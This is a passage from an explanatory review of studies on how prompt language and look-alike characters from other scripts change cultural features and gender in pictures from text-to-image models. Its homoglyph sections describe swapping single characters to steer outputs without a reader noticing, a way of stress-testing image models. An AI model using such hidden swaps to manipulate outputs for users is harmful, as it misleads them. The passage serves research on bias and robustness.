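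Scores from early layers are hard to interpret because the pictures from those layers are often close to visual noise. A score near zero can mean that a picture shows neither culture, rather than a balance of the two. The team also had to calculate new averages for each layer, which could account for part of the change in scores between layers. The separation between languages within Kandinsky 3 is better evidence because it appears when languages are compared at the same layer.

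### Does the score match what people see?

Three annotators, one each from German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds, looked at 450 of the pictures. For each picture, they chose the best-fitting culture from five: the one the prompt named, one that matched the prompt's language, and three picked at random. Their majority choice agreed with the SoS score 74.0% of the time and with CLIPScore 78.2% of the time.

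SoS did slightly worse than CLIPScore overall because of English prompts, on which it was right only 51% of the time, compared with 86% for CLIPScore. Pictures from English prompts are more varied, so their average represents them poorly. Without English, SoS was right 79.1% of the time and CLIPScore 76.3%. SoS did clearly better for Japanese, Hindi and Turkish, but worse for Finnish and German. When SoS put a picture on the surface side, people agreed 94.8% of the time, so it seldom indicates a surface effect that people can't see.

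The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), mostly because they disagreed about the random options. None of them had a Finnish, Ethiopian or Arab background, and they may have recognised those cultures by the same clichés that the models use.

### Snow, sand and butterflies

The score shows that the language of a prompt changes the pictures, but not how. The researchers had a VQA model describe every picture, then searched the descriptions for words that were unusually common for one language. An annotator checked the words against 300 pictures and found 96.4% of them correct.

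| Prompt language | Model | What appeared | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | Stable Diffusion | Trees, often in snow | Over 68% |
| Amharic | Stable Diffusion 3 | Arid or sandy ground, bushes | Over 20% |
| Hindi | AltDiffusion | Saris | Over 16% |
| Chinese | Kandinsky 2.1 | Blood | About 25% |
| Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Amharic | Kandinsky 3 | Butterflies, dreamlike scenes | Over 30% |

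The pictures were supposed to show people of 171 identities, few of whom have any connection with snow or saris. The first three rows look like familiar stereotypes. Urman and colleagues also found snow in rewritten prompts for Finland, but here no language model had added it to the prompt.

The team also counted how many of the visual stereotypes listed in SeeGULL appeared among the distinctive words. FLUX.1's pictures from Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the list for Chinese people, while its pictures from Finnish prompts covered none of the list for Finns. But the only visual stereotype listed for Finns is "sauna", so pictures of snowy forests would not count. The Chinese list includes words such as "red", "bright" and "thin", which could turn up in almost any set of pictures. The open search for distinctive words is therefore a better guide than the fixed list.

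### Cultural association or poor understanding?

Holtermann and colleagues suggest that Kandinsky 3 associates languages it does not know with a dreamlike style. This style can include butterflies, which are not a stereotype of India, Korea or Ethiopia. Such pictures resemble one another, so they can get negative SoS scores without looking like any particular culture. The SoS score measures only whether pictures from the same language look alike, so it cannot distinguish this shared style from a true cultural association.

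*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used a different test, suggests that the distinction matters. The researchers gave image models prompts in 15 languages for subjects such as a metal box or a silver milk jug, without naming a culture. Two AI models then chose each picture's culture from a list of 15 or marked it as unrecognisable. For six existing image models, the chosen culture matched the prompt's language for only 9–25% of pictures, compared with about 6% for guessing. Most pictures looked culturally neutral or leaned toward English-speaking countries.

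Stable Diffusion XL came last in that test, at 9.4%, although it had the strongest surface tendency of the seven models in the SoS study. AltDiffusion, which leaned toward meaning, reached 23.1%. If the surface tendency consisted mainly of recognisable local culture, Stable Diffusion XL's pictures should have been among the easiest to place. The comparison is rough, because the pictures in one study showed people with named identities and those in the other showed mostly unlabelled subjects, but it fits the idea that much of the surface effect is not cultural.

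Naming the culture in the prompt raised AltDiffusion's result from 23.1% to 44.4%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models have the cultural knowledge but that a foreign word alone often fails to bring it out. They count a culturally neutral picture of a milk jug as a failure, while Holtermann and colleagues worry about pictures that place a German in a Finnish forest. Holtermann and colleagues point out that how far the prompt's language should shape the picture depends on the request. A president's house might reasonably follow the user's language, but a medieval knight should not.

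### Gender across languages

The language of a prompt also affects who appears in the picture. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) gives one example in which a model drew almost the same picture for English "doctor" and German "Doktor", but with a different apparent gender. German, like Arabic, French, Italian and Spanish, has separate masculine and feminine words for many jobs, and by convention the masculine is also used when the gender is unknown. A gender-neutral English prompt may therefore have no exact translation.

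The researchers tested this with a benchmark called MAGBIG, which covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages. Five multilingual models each generated 100 faces for each of 3,630 prompts, more than 1.8 million pictures in all. Software classified each face as a man's or a woman's. The bias for a prompt is how far the result is from an even split, which is a chosen standard and doesn't describe any country's workforce. For example, 90 men and 10 women give |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.4. The score for a language is the average over all its prompts.

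Every model was biased in every language, mostly toward men. The size of the bias varied by language, but the variation didn't follow grammar. English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese have gender-neutral job words, but prompts in these languages still produced biased pictures. French and Spanish both use the masculine as the default, yet one model, MultiFusion, was much more biased in Spanish than in French. What the models learned about jobs in each language seems to matter more than that language's rules for nouns.

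Friedrich and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by rewording the prompt. They replaced "an accountant" with "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". This lowered the bias on average, but substantial bias remained, and the pictures matched the job title less well. The models also needed 5 to 13 more attempts to produce 100 visible faces.

The German gender star combines the masculine and feminine forms of a word, as in "Jurist\*in" for a male or female lawyer. Using it in prompts reduced the bias slightly more than the longer descriptions did, but mainly by replacing men with women in the images. This happened because the tokenizer splits the word into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending. The feminine word "Juristin" has the same first and last tokens, and the rare star between them appears to change little. Explicitly feminine job titles produced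 images of women almost every time, so the models were able to draw women in these jobs.

Some of the lowest bias scores came from languages that a model did not officially support, such as Arabic and Japanese in MultiFusion. The pictures for these languages were close to random, and the researchers sometimes needed thousands of attempts to get 100 faces. A low bias score, like a negative SoS score, can therefore be a sign of poor understanding.

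The study left out DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3, partly because running the benchmark on both would have cost over $30,000. The researchers also point out that such systems may translate the prompt first. In that case, the user's language could still affect gender in the images, but through the translation instead of the image model.

### Why values barely change

The language of a prompt can add snow or saris to a picture or change a person's gender, but Lyu and colleagues found little sign that it changes the values in the picture. When they switched from English to Chinese without naming a country, none of the 36 scores, for six systems on six dimensions, changed sign. In the three commercial systems, switching from English to Hindi or Thai typically changed a score by 0.07 or 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1.

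The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things and used different prompts. A forest behind a family changes the SoS score but doesn't show whether the parents let the children help set the rules. The prompt "a German person" leaves nearly everything in the picture open, while "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom" specifies the people, the place and the activity.

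Ventura and colleagues reported value differences between languages. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, for instance, BLIP-2 rated the pictures for Hindi and Arabic as more "ancient" and those for English as more "modern". These results combine translated prompts with prompts that named a nationality, so they do not isolate the effect of language. BLIP-2's ratings were also unstable. When asked to place pictures on a scale from traditional (−1) to rational (1), it scored the Chinese ones −0.83 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.95 for version 1.4. The pictures for all ten languages fell on the rational side for version 1.4 and on the traditional side for 2.1. This reversal supports the objection by Lyu and colleagues that such broad questions do not separate values from a picture's content or style.

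The two studies also had no models in common. The SoS study tested seven, and Lyu and colleagues tested six newer ones, which often process the prompt before drawing. In the examples from their paper, the English and Chinese versions of a scene have much the same composition and content. Language may therefore have less effect on appearance in these newer models too, but nobody has yet reported SoS scores for them.

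Lyu and colleagues also left out the cases where language was most likely to matter. In preliminary tests, the three downloadable models followed Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably than English and Chinese ones, so the team tested those models only in English and Chinese. For example, HiDream-O1 drew a couple at leisure when prompted in English or Chinese, but not in Hindi or Thai. The finding that language matters little therefore applies to languages the models follow reliably, whereas the strongest surface effects in AltDiffusion came from languages it had never been trained to handle.

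## How one look-alike character changes the picture

A single letter from another script can change which culture appears in a generated picture, just as the prompt's language can, but it is much harder to notice. Struppek and colleagues were the first to study this effect in image generation. They swapped or added single characters in short English prompts, then compared the pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with those from the unaltered prompts. Like normal users, they could only enter prompts and see the finished pictures. The DALL-E 2 tests ran from August to December 2022, so the results describe models of that generation.

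### A swap in a minor word

In the prompt "A photo of an actress", the researchers replaced only the "o" in "of" with a round character from another script. The word "of" adds almost nothing to the picture, and many readers would not notice the change on screen. DALL-E 2 drew women from a variety of cultural backgrounds when given the ordinary prompt. When the replacement character was Korean, Arabic or Indian, nearly all the women had facial features, clothes or jewellery that suggested the region where people use the script. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced similar results, although the cultural signs were sometimes less clear.

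The researchers changed only the first letter of the prompt "A city in bright sunshine". The unchanged prompt produced cities in various architectural styles. With the Greek capital Α, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek buildings, and two of the four pictures looked like Athens, with Mount Lycabettus in view. The Scandinavian Å produced small, colourful houses by the water, like those in Bergen or Trondheim.

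The results for "A photo of a flag" are the easiest to check, because readers can identify a flag's country without having to judge faces or styles. DALL-E 2 tended to draw American flags from the ordinary prompt and Greek flags when a Greek letter replaced the "A". The Cyrillic letter in its place led to flags from a range of European countries.

DALL-E 2 returned four pictures per prompt, and the researchers printed all four, so they left out no failures within a set. But they chose which prompts and characters to publish, and four pictures are too few to estimate how often the effect occurs.

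Swapping a letter in an important word can remove the subject from the picture. In an earlier version of the paper, Struppek and colleagues replaced the "B" in "Big Ben in the rain" with its Cyrillic look-alike, and DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without Big Ben. To remove New York, they had to change a letter in both words. The model apparently no longer recognised the altered names. When the foreign letter is in "a" or "of", the picture still shows an actress, and only her apparent culture changes.

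### How Relative Bias works

To measure the effect over many pictures, the researchers devised a score called Relative Bias. It is the average percentage rise in CLIP similarity to a prompt that names the expected culture. For one pair of pictures, the calculation has four steps:

1. Start with a prompt that has a gap, such as "A small ▢ town".
2. Generate one picture with the gap closed ("A small town") and one with the character in the gap ("A small ο town", with a Greek ο). In Stable Diffusion, both start from the same noise.
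3. Fill the gap with the name of the expected culture ("A small Greek town"), and use CLIP to measure how similar each picture is to that sentence.
4. Calculate the percentage change from the first picture to the second.

The image model never receives the word "Greek", which appears only in the sentence used for scoring. If z is that sentence, x the picture from the ordinary prompt and x′ the picture from the prompt with the extra character, then

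Relative Bias = average of [cos(x′, z) − cos(x, z)] / cos(x, z)

A rise in similarity from 0.20 to 0.26 is therefore a rise of 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Here are three pairs with invented figures:

| Pair | Similarity without the character | Similarity with the character | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | +30% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −15% |
| Average | | | +5% |

The average of 5% hides the differences between pictures. The similarity changed strongly for one picture, stayed the same for another and moved in the wrong direction for a third. The percentages also depend on the starting similarity. The first pair's rise of 0.06 would count as 50% if the similarity had started at 0.12.

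### Thirty prompts and five characters

The researchers wrote three sets of ten prompts, each with a gap for the character:

| Set | Examples |
|---|---|
| People | "A photo of a ▢ actress", "The face of a ▢ child", "An old ▢ person" |
| Buildings | "A ▢ city in bright sunshine", "A famous ▢ monument", "A small ▢ town" |
| Miscellaneous | "Traditional ▢ food", "A photo of the ▢ national flag", "A depiction of ▢ culture" |

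For each prompt and character, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 100 pictures with the character and 100 without it, using the same seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise). This gave 1,000 pairs per character in each set. DALL-E 2 did not let users fix the seed, so a difference between two of its pictures could be due to chance. Cost also limited the team to four DALL-E 2 pictures per prompt. DALL-E 2's scores varied much more than Stable Diffusion's but showed a broadly similar pattern.

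The five characters were Greek ο, Cyrillic о, Arabic ه, Korean ㅇ, and ọ, an o with a dot below that some African languages use. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Greek letter mainly affected images of buildings, which the researchers expected because ancient Greek architecture is distinctive. The Korean letter and ọ strongly affected images of people, the Arabic letter affected all three sets, and the Cyrillic letter had a weaker but noticeable effect.

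A second measure is easier to interpret. The researchers showed the same pictures to BLIP-2, a visual question answering model, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a building was in Greek style. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, first for the ordinary prompts and then for those with the extra character.

| Character | People | Buildings | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek ο | 0.8% → 9.8% | 6.9% → 54.5% | 8.9% → 43.3% |
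| Cyrillic о | 0.5% → 1.3% | 0% → 10.5% | 1.9% → 8.9% |
| Arabic ه | 4.7% → 45.4% | 0% → 39.1% | 15.8% → 60.0% |
| Korean ㅇ | 0.8% → 67.7% | 0% → 3.4% | 21.8% → 55.7% |
| ọ, scored as African | 12.3% → 99.1% | 0.9% → 34.8% | 19.7% → 64.1% |

These figures largely agree with the pattern in Relative Bias and also show the size of the effect. One Greek letter raised the share of Greek-style buildings from about one in fourteen to more than half, but the Korean letter almost never produced a building that BLIP-2 identified as Korean.

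The "yes" answers for the miscellaneous set need some caution. BLIP-2 detected Korean influence in 21.8% of the pictures made without any Korean letter, although those prompts named no culture. It probably gives "yes" answers too readily to a question as broad as whether a picture shows a culture's influence. Comparing the shares of "yes" answers with and without the letter removes some of this error, since BLIP-2 answered the same question about both groups of pictures.

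The characters that are hardest to spot had the least effect on pictures of people. Greek ο and Cyrillic о look nearly identical to the Latin letter in many fonts, and they raised the "yes" share for people by only 9 points and less than 1 point, respectively. The three characters with large effects on pictures of people look different enough that a careful reader could notice them, especially the one with the dot. Struppek and colleagues point out that readers seldom have the ordinary prompt to compare with the altered one, and that how noticeable a swap is depends heavily on the font.

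### From hidden swaps to visible gaps

The measurements also differed slightly from the published examples. In the actress and city pictures, the foreign character replaced a letter in the prompt. In the 30 measured prompts, it stood alone between two words, because removing a letter could have affected the result in other ways. A lone "ο" in "A small ο town" is easy to spot, so the figures measure how strongly a character can influence the picture, not how well an invisible swap works.

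The gap's position also helps the character influence the picture. In most of the prompts, the gap is where an English speaker would put "Greek" or "Korean", and the researchers compare the character to an adjective. Some of the miscellaneous prompts already ask for a tradition, a national flag or a cultural festival, so the character only has to indicate which culture. The swap in "of" lacks these advantages and may have a weaker effect on average, but the paper provides only example pictures for it.

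### Can CLIP judge pictures made with CLIP?

Relative Bias uses one CLIP model to score pictures that another CLIP model helped to create. If both learned the same narrow associations with Greece, a picture that matches them will get a high score, whether or not a Greek person would recognise the place. The researchers reduced the overlap by scoring with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, whose training data differs from that of the OpenAI encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. But both models learned from captioned pictures on the web, so they could still share many associations.

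Even that separation disappears for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which the team tested as an extra. Ventura and colleagues list OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 as its text encoder. Even with the shared encoder, Relative Bias was generally lower than in version 1.5, except for the Korean letter, where it seemed to be higher.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how well CLIP handles this kind of task. Holtermann and colleagues tested a CLIP comparison based partly on the method from the homoglyph study. The comparison agreed with people on most pictures, but it was less accurate than their own score for all the non-European prompt languages. They used CLIP to choose which of two cultures better fitted one picture, whereas Relative Bias uses it to compare how well two pictures fit one culture. That is closer to the test by Basu and colleagues, in which CLIP did little better than guessing. Averaging over 1,000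 pairs reduces random errors in Relative Bias but not errors that always go in the same direction.

Struppek and colleagues did not ask people to rate the pictures. BLIP-2 is a partial check on CLIP because it answers a question instead of comparing embeddings, but it could share some of CLIP's stereotypes. The flags are therefore valuable evidence because anyone can check them, although there are only a few.

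### Choosing the expected culture

To calculate Relative Bias, the researchers have to name one culture for each character, so the score can miss a shift toward any other culture. For example, the flags in the Cyrillic pictures came from many European countries. These pictures would get a low average score for any single nationality, even though the letter had clearly changed the result. This may partly explain the low scores for Cyrillic.

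A high score has the opposite weakness, because the pictures might also have moved closer to cultures that nobody tested. Suppose the ordinary prompt gives an American-looking town and adding the Greek letter gives an old stone village. The village could be closer than the town to "Italian" and "Turkish" as well as "Greek". Scoring the pictures made with the Greek letter against "Korean" and "Arabic" too would be a useful control, but the researchers report scores only for the expected culture.

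The researchers tested different words for ọ by keeping the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 but replacing "African" in the scoring sentence with adjectives for the ten most populous African countries, such as "Nigerian" and "Kenyan". Most gave a similar pattern, but the scores were low for "Egyptian", "South African" and "Algerian". The researchers suggest that Egypt's stereotypical culture differs from that of most other African countries, that the word "South" may distort the embedding, and that CLIP may not have learned to link "Algerian" with stereotypical African content.

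If the last explanation is right, the pictures scored poorly for Algeria because CLIP does not apply a general stereotype of Africa to that country. The pictures had not changed, so the low score depends on CLIP's associations with a word. Struppek and colleagues therefore recommend checking beforehand that CLIP connects real pictures from a culture with the chosen adjective.

### When a higher score is not a stereotype

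A rise in Relative Bias shows that the pictures moved toward the named culture as CLIP represents it, but not that they became stereotypical or offensive. If the Greek letter in "A photo of the ▢ national flag" produces a Greek flag, the score should rise, but the picture contains no stereotype. A careful picture of a modern street in Athens and a clichéd picture of white columns could get the same score.

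The name of the measure can mislead because Struppek and colleagues use "bias" neutrally, to mean an inclination for or against something. They separate changes to sensitive features, such as people's appearance, from changes to less sensitive ones, such as food or architecture, but accept that people will draw the line differently. They also suggest that users could deliberately add a letter from their own script to move the picture away from the Western default.

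To identify stereotypes, researchers would need the kind of evidence discussed earlier for named cultures, such as a traditional garment that keeps appearing in scenes where it does not belong. The study's prompts are poorly suited to providing it because many ask for traditional or famous things. "A photo of a ▢ family" would be a better starting point than "A drawing of a traditional ▢ dress".

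### One letter, two cultures

Å and ọ are both extended Latin letters, which some languages add to the basic alphabet. Even a character from the Latin script can therefore produce the effect if the model associates it with particular places.

The letter ọ is in both the Vietnamese alphabet and the International African Alphabet, which people use for several African languages. It led to Vietnamese imagery in DALL-E 2 and African imagery in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Which culture appears depends on what each model learned, and Struppek and colleagues trace the effect to the text encoder. They also found clearer effects from characters with a narrower range of use, such as Greek letters, which people write mainly in Greece and Cyprus.

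The researchers scored ọ as "African" in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 but as "Vietnamese" in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.1. This suggests that they chose the label to fit each model's pictures. That is reasonable for describing an effect, but it makes a high score less surprising.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two measures also give conflicting results for this letter. The researchers describe its Relative Bias as almost gone, yet with ọ in the prompt, BLIP-2 recognised Vietnamese style in 51.9% of the building pictures, up from none. The size of the letter's effect in this model is unclear, because BLIP-2 is not reliable here either. It also detected Vietnamese influence in 45.3% of the miscellaneous pictures from the ordinary prompts.

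The results for Korean are more consistent. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the letter ㅇ raised the "yes" share for people from 1.1% to 78.4%, and for buildings from 0% to 46.4%. In a version of AltDiffusion trained on 18 languages, the share for people rose only from 0.3% to 24%. The effect therefore appears in more than one model, but its strength varies widely. Holtermann and colleagues add that the study covers only a few homoglyphs and therefore a narrow range of cultures.

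### Longer prompts weaken the effect

Struppek and colleagues used short prompts because the models of the time often misunderstood complicated ones. In longer prompts, one foreign character could have a weaker effect or no noticeable effect. They showed this with Stable Diffusion, using prompts like those experienced users write, such as "A photo close-up of a beautiful black haired woman" followed by terms like "fashion editorial", "studio photography" and "8k".

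The researchers then replaced one, two or three letters in these prompts. Replacing more letters could restore part of the effect, but it also gives a reader more chances to notice the change.

Explicit details can also override the character. In a similar prompt for a blonde-haired man, the hair colour could conflict with the appearance that the Korean letter or ọ would otherwise produce. A celebrity's name can have the same effect because it already determines what the person looks like. Like the Western default, the character seems to matter most where the prompt leaves details unspecified.

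These tests consist of example pictures without scores, so they do not show how long a prompt must be before the effect disappears. A system that revises prompts, for example by expanding "A photo of an actress" into a detailed paragraph, may remove the odd letter. Even if the letter survives, the added details could weaken its effect. Struppek and colleagues did not test a system with visible prompt revision.

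### Letters that spell nothing

Ventura and colleagues found a similar effect while building CulText2I, their set of pictures from prompts in ten languages. When they added one Arabic, Russian or German letter to "a photo of a king", Stable Diffusion drew kings with features of the matching culture. They published these pictures as an illustration and did not measure how often a single letter has this effect.

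The researchers also tested strings of letters, since a well-chosen string might carry stronger cultural associations than a single letter, even if it spells nothing. They used a search method called PEZ to find such strings for Stable Diffusion 2.1. PEZ starts with an English prompt, such as "a photo of food", plus a few letters. It calculates which changes to those letters would bring the embedding of the whole prompt closer to a target, then repeats this to improve the string. For each language, the search could use only that language's alphabet.

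The researchers tried two kinds of target. One was the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo with Russian style". The other was the average embedding of four pictures found on Google, for example for "Russian food". They ran the search for six subjects (city, food, king, market, nature and car), ten languages and strings of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 letters. That makes 300 prompts for each kind of target, or 600 in all.

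To score the pictures, they used their CLIP-based measure of national association. The results below are for the strings with a phrase as the target:

| Language | Right nationality | Comparison with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 100% | Equal to naming the nationality in English |
| Hindi | 100% | Equal to naming the nationality in English |
| Arabic | 83% | Equal to naming the nationality in English |
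| Hebrew | 67% | Equal to naming the nationality in English |
| Russian | 50% | Equal to naming the nationality in English |
| English and French | Not stated | Equal to or better than translated prompts, by up to 16% |
| Spanish and Greek | Not stated | No better than random strings or the other kinds of prompt |

The researchers mention no separate result for German. Strings aimed at the Google pictures produced similar trends. Longer strings were not clearly better than shorter ones, which fits the finding that one letter can be enough.

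For five languages, a string with no intended meaning identified the culture as well as a word like "Russian" or "Chinese" did, though for Russian both methods succeeded only half the time. The samples also had only six subjects, so one extra success adds about 17 percentage points, and a single subject could account for the improvement of up to 16% in English and French.

A larger problem is that the search and the test use nearly the same measure. The search looks for letters that bring the prompt close to "a photo with Russian style" in OpenCLIP, and the test then checks whether the picture is close to that phrase in OpenCLIP. This favours the optimised strings over ordinary translations, although success is not automatic because the generated picture still has to match the phrase. The English and French comparison also used BLIP-2's answers about the country of origin, which are a more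 independent check.

Fifteen annotators reviewed 1,728 pictures, including some made with random strings, and three people judged each set of four. Their majority answer matched the intended culture 74.4% of the time. But this figure also covers pictures made with translated prompts and prompts that named a nationality, so we can't tell from it how well the random strings worked.

The strings may also have more meaning than they appear to. Nearly every Chinese character has a meaning, so the search could have found characters used in words for China or Chinese things. In alphabetic languages, a string of up to ten letters could contain part of a real word. The English results suggest that something like this can happen. English strings use the same basic letters as the rest of the prompt, so any improvement must come from the particular combination of letters.

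## Why the text encoder links scripts to cultures

Struppek and colleagues tested CLIP and identified the text encoder as the root cause of the homoglyph effect. The tokenizer gives a Greek omicron and a Latin "o" different tokens before the encoder processes them, so CLIP treats them as unrelated characters.

### From letter to token

The copy of CLIP's tokenizer code on Hugging Face first repairs garbled characters in a prompt, changes capitals to lowercase, and splits the text into words, digits and punctuation. It then converts each to bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. Finally, it joins neighbouring pieces that appear as a pair on a fixed list, and repeats this until no listed pair remains. The remaining pieces are the tokens.

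The code treats letters of every script as letters, so a Greek omicron in "of" stays in the same word as the "f":

| Step | "of" with a Latin o | "οf" with a Greek omicron |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode codes | U+006F, U+0066 | U+03BF, U+0066 |
| Bytes, in base 16 | 6F, 66 | CE, BF, 66 |
| Tokens | One, number 539 | Almost certainly two or three |

Scrapbox's *CLIP*, a page of notes, shows 539 as the token for "of" in "a painting of a cat". If a Greek omicron replaces the "o", the word becomes two tokens if the tokenizer's list pairs the omicron's bytes, CE and BF, and three if it doesn't. It would be a single token only if the list included an omicron followed by a Latin "f", a combination hardly anyone writes. With two or three tokens, the encoder receives the omicron, whole or split, and a separate "f" instead of the word "of".

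The tokenizer also marks the last piece of every word, as the MindFormers version of the code shows. The lone omicron in "A small ο town" gets this end-of-word mark, but the omicron in "οf" does not, so the two produce different tokens. This is another reason not to apply the Relative Bias measurements, which used the lone letter, directly to hidden swaps.

CLIP can process any character. Its vocabulary, which has 49,408 tokens according to Mintlify's OpenCLIP documentation, includes every possible byte, so the tokenizer can encode a script byte by byte when it lacks longer tokens for it. One user tried to find the non-English sentences in a dataset by counting "unknown" tokens, but complained in the forum post *Urgent! Weird behavior of CLIPTokenizer when encoding out of vocabulary /non-English text* that the tokenizer broke foreign text into known tokens instead.

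An experiment with synthetic speech supports the idea that the character codes cause the problem. *Pixel-TTS* (2026) compared a model that reads text as character codes with one that reads an image of the text. It replaced a growing share of the letters with homoglyphs, which look nearly the same but have different codes. The first model's word error rate rose from 27% to 120% (it can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors), while the second model's rose from 5% to 35%.

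### Why a rare letter points to a place

Training adjusts the numbers for each token separately. The text encoder then combines each token with information from the tokens before it. A Greek letter in "of" can therefore change the embedding of "actress" later in the prompt. It can also affect the picture through its own embedding.

The captions probably explain why these embeddings point toward Greece. LAION-5B, a public collection that researchers have used to train versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion, has 5.85 billion captioned images. According to Schuhmann (2022), 2.32 billion of the captions are in English. A mostly English caption can still include a name or phrase in another script. The Latin "o" appears in captions for all kinds of pictures, but an omicron usually appears in a Greek word, often in the caption for a picture of a Greek island, church or meal.

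Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.2% of all the pictures show Greece, but 70% of those with an omicron in the caption do. A picture with an omicron in its caption is then 350 times as likely as the average picture to show Greece. A Latin "o" barely changes the odds, because nearly every caption has one. Training therefore teaches the encoder to associate the omicron with Greek scenes, even if the encoder has never learned the word that contains it.

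The same reasoning fits the weaker effect of the Cyrillic letter, since people in many countries write in Cyrillic. This explanation is still an inference, because Struppek and colleagues did not count the captions that contain each letter or train an encoder without those captions. They suggest, however, that a text encoder can learn such associations from relatively few examples.

### Clusters and cultural directions

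Struppek and colleagues ran three tests on CLIP's embeddings. In the first, they embedded single characters from various scripts and plotted the results with t-SNE, which reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Characters from the same script formed clusters.

CLIP can therefore tell scripts apart, but Greek letters could cluster together even if CLIP didn't link them to Greece. Part of the clustering may come from how the letters are encoded as bytes. In UTF-8, lowercase Greek letters begin with the byte CE or CF and lowercase Russian letters with D0 or D1, so letters from the same script can share a token.

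The second test changed the embedding but left the prompt alone. The researchers subtracted the embedding of the Latin "o" from that of a non-Latin character and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary prompt:

shifted embedding = E(prompt) + [E(non-Latin character) − E(Latin o)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that "A man sitting at a table" has the embedding (2, 1, 0), the Latin "o" has (1, 1, 0) and a Korean letter has (1, 0, 2). Subtracting the Latin letter's embedding from the Korean letter's gives (0, −1, 2), and adding that difference to the prompt's embedding gives the shifted prompt, (2, 0, 2).

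Stable Diffusion's pictures then showed cultural features like those the letters themselves produce. Every word in the prompt was intact, so the effect cannot depend on a foreign letter corrupting a word. The researchers conclude that the difference between the letters is a direction in the embedding space that points toward a culture.

This is the most direct of the three tests, but its results are example pictures without scores. The paper also reports no control that adds a random difference of the same size, which would have shown whether other disturbances produce cultural signs too. The image model also matters, because it must have learned what to draw when an embedding moves in that direction. But when the researchers later retrained only the text encoder, nearly all of the homoglyph effect disappeared, which is strong evidence that the cue enters through the text encoder.

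### The association test

The third test checks whether the letters of a script are close to words for the matching culture. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, adapts a psychological test of people's unconscious associations. For Greek, Struppek and colleagues used four sets:

| Set | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ten Latin letters | a, e, o |
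| B | Ten Greek letters | α, ε, ο |
| X | Seven Western words or names | "USA", "Western", "Berlin" |
| Y | Seven Greek words or names | "Greece", "Athens", "Crete" |

Each word w gets a score for how much closer it is to the Latin letters than to the Greek ones:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d compares the two groups of words:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words)

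Here is the calculation with invented figures and only two words in each group:

| Word | Average similarity to Latin letters | Average similarity to Greek letters | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.50 | 0.44 | +0.06 |
| American | 0.48 | 0.46 | +0.02 |
| Greece | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Athens | 0.43 | 0.49 | −0.06 |

The group averages are +0.04 and −0.04, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.045, so d is about 1.8. With groups of equal size, d cannot be higher than 2.

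The test checks how easily chance could produce the result by shuffling the words. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 words into two groups of seven, and the p-value is the share of those divisions that separate the scores at least as well as the real division. It cannot be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

The researchers ran the test on the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on M-CLIP's *XLM-Roberta-Large-Vit-L-14*, which extends OpenAI's English text encoder to other languages.

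| Script | CLIP: d | CLIP: p | M-CLIP: d | M-CLIP: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

For CLIP, no other division of the words showed a larger effect than the real one for Greek, Cyrillic or Arabic. The effect for African letters was smaller, which Struppek and colleagues attribute to languages outside Africa that use some of the same letters. They also used only five African characters, compared with ten for every other script.

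A large d does not mean a large effect on pictures. In the invented example, similarities differ by at most 0.06, yet d is near its maximum because the two groups separate so cleanly. In the real results, Cyrillic had the highest d but the weakest effect on pictures of people. One of the African characters, ọ, had a very strong effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5, although its script had the lowest d.

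The test is also limited because every version compares a culture with the same Western words. A high score for Greek shows that Greek letters are closer to "Athens" than to "Berlin", relative to Latin letters, but they might be equally close to "Cairo" or "Seoul". A stricter check would compare Greek words with Korean ones, using Greek and Korean letters.

### What the multilingual result means

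None of the M-CLIP results is statistically significant, and Struppek and colleagues conclude that training on many languages might reduce the homoglyph effect. But a real, moderate association could still go undetected, especially with so few words.

With seven words in each group, d must be roughly 0.9 for p to fall below 0.05. The value of 0.40 for African letters could therefore reflect a real association that the test was too small to confirm. Testing more words and reporting a range of plausible values for d would show how large the association could be.

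Even so, the M-CLIP results give some reason to expect a weaker effect. All five values are far below CLIP's, and three are negative, which is the opposite of what a link between a script and its culture would produce.

The researchers tested only M-CLIP's embeddings and generated no pictures with it. In AltDiffusion, which also has a multilingual encoder, the Korean letter still clearly changed the pictures of people, though less than in Stable Diffusion. Multilingual training can apparently weaken the effect without removing it.

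A likely reason multilingual encoders link scripts to cultures less strongly is that they learn from foreign text on every subject. They encounter omicrons in the Greek words for rain, dog and bicycle, so the letter is weaker evidence of a Greek scene. They also learn to place those words near their English translations, which they could not do well if every Greek letter shifted a word's representation toward Greek culture.

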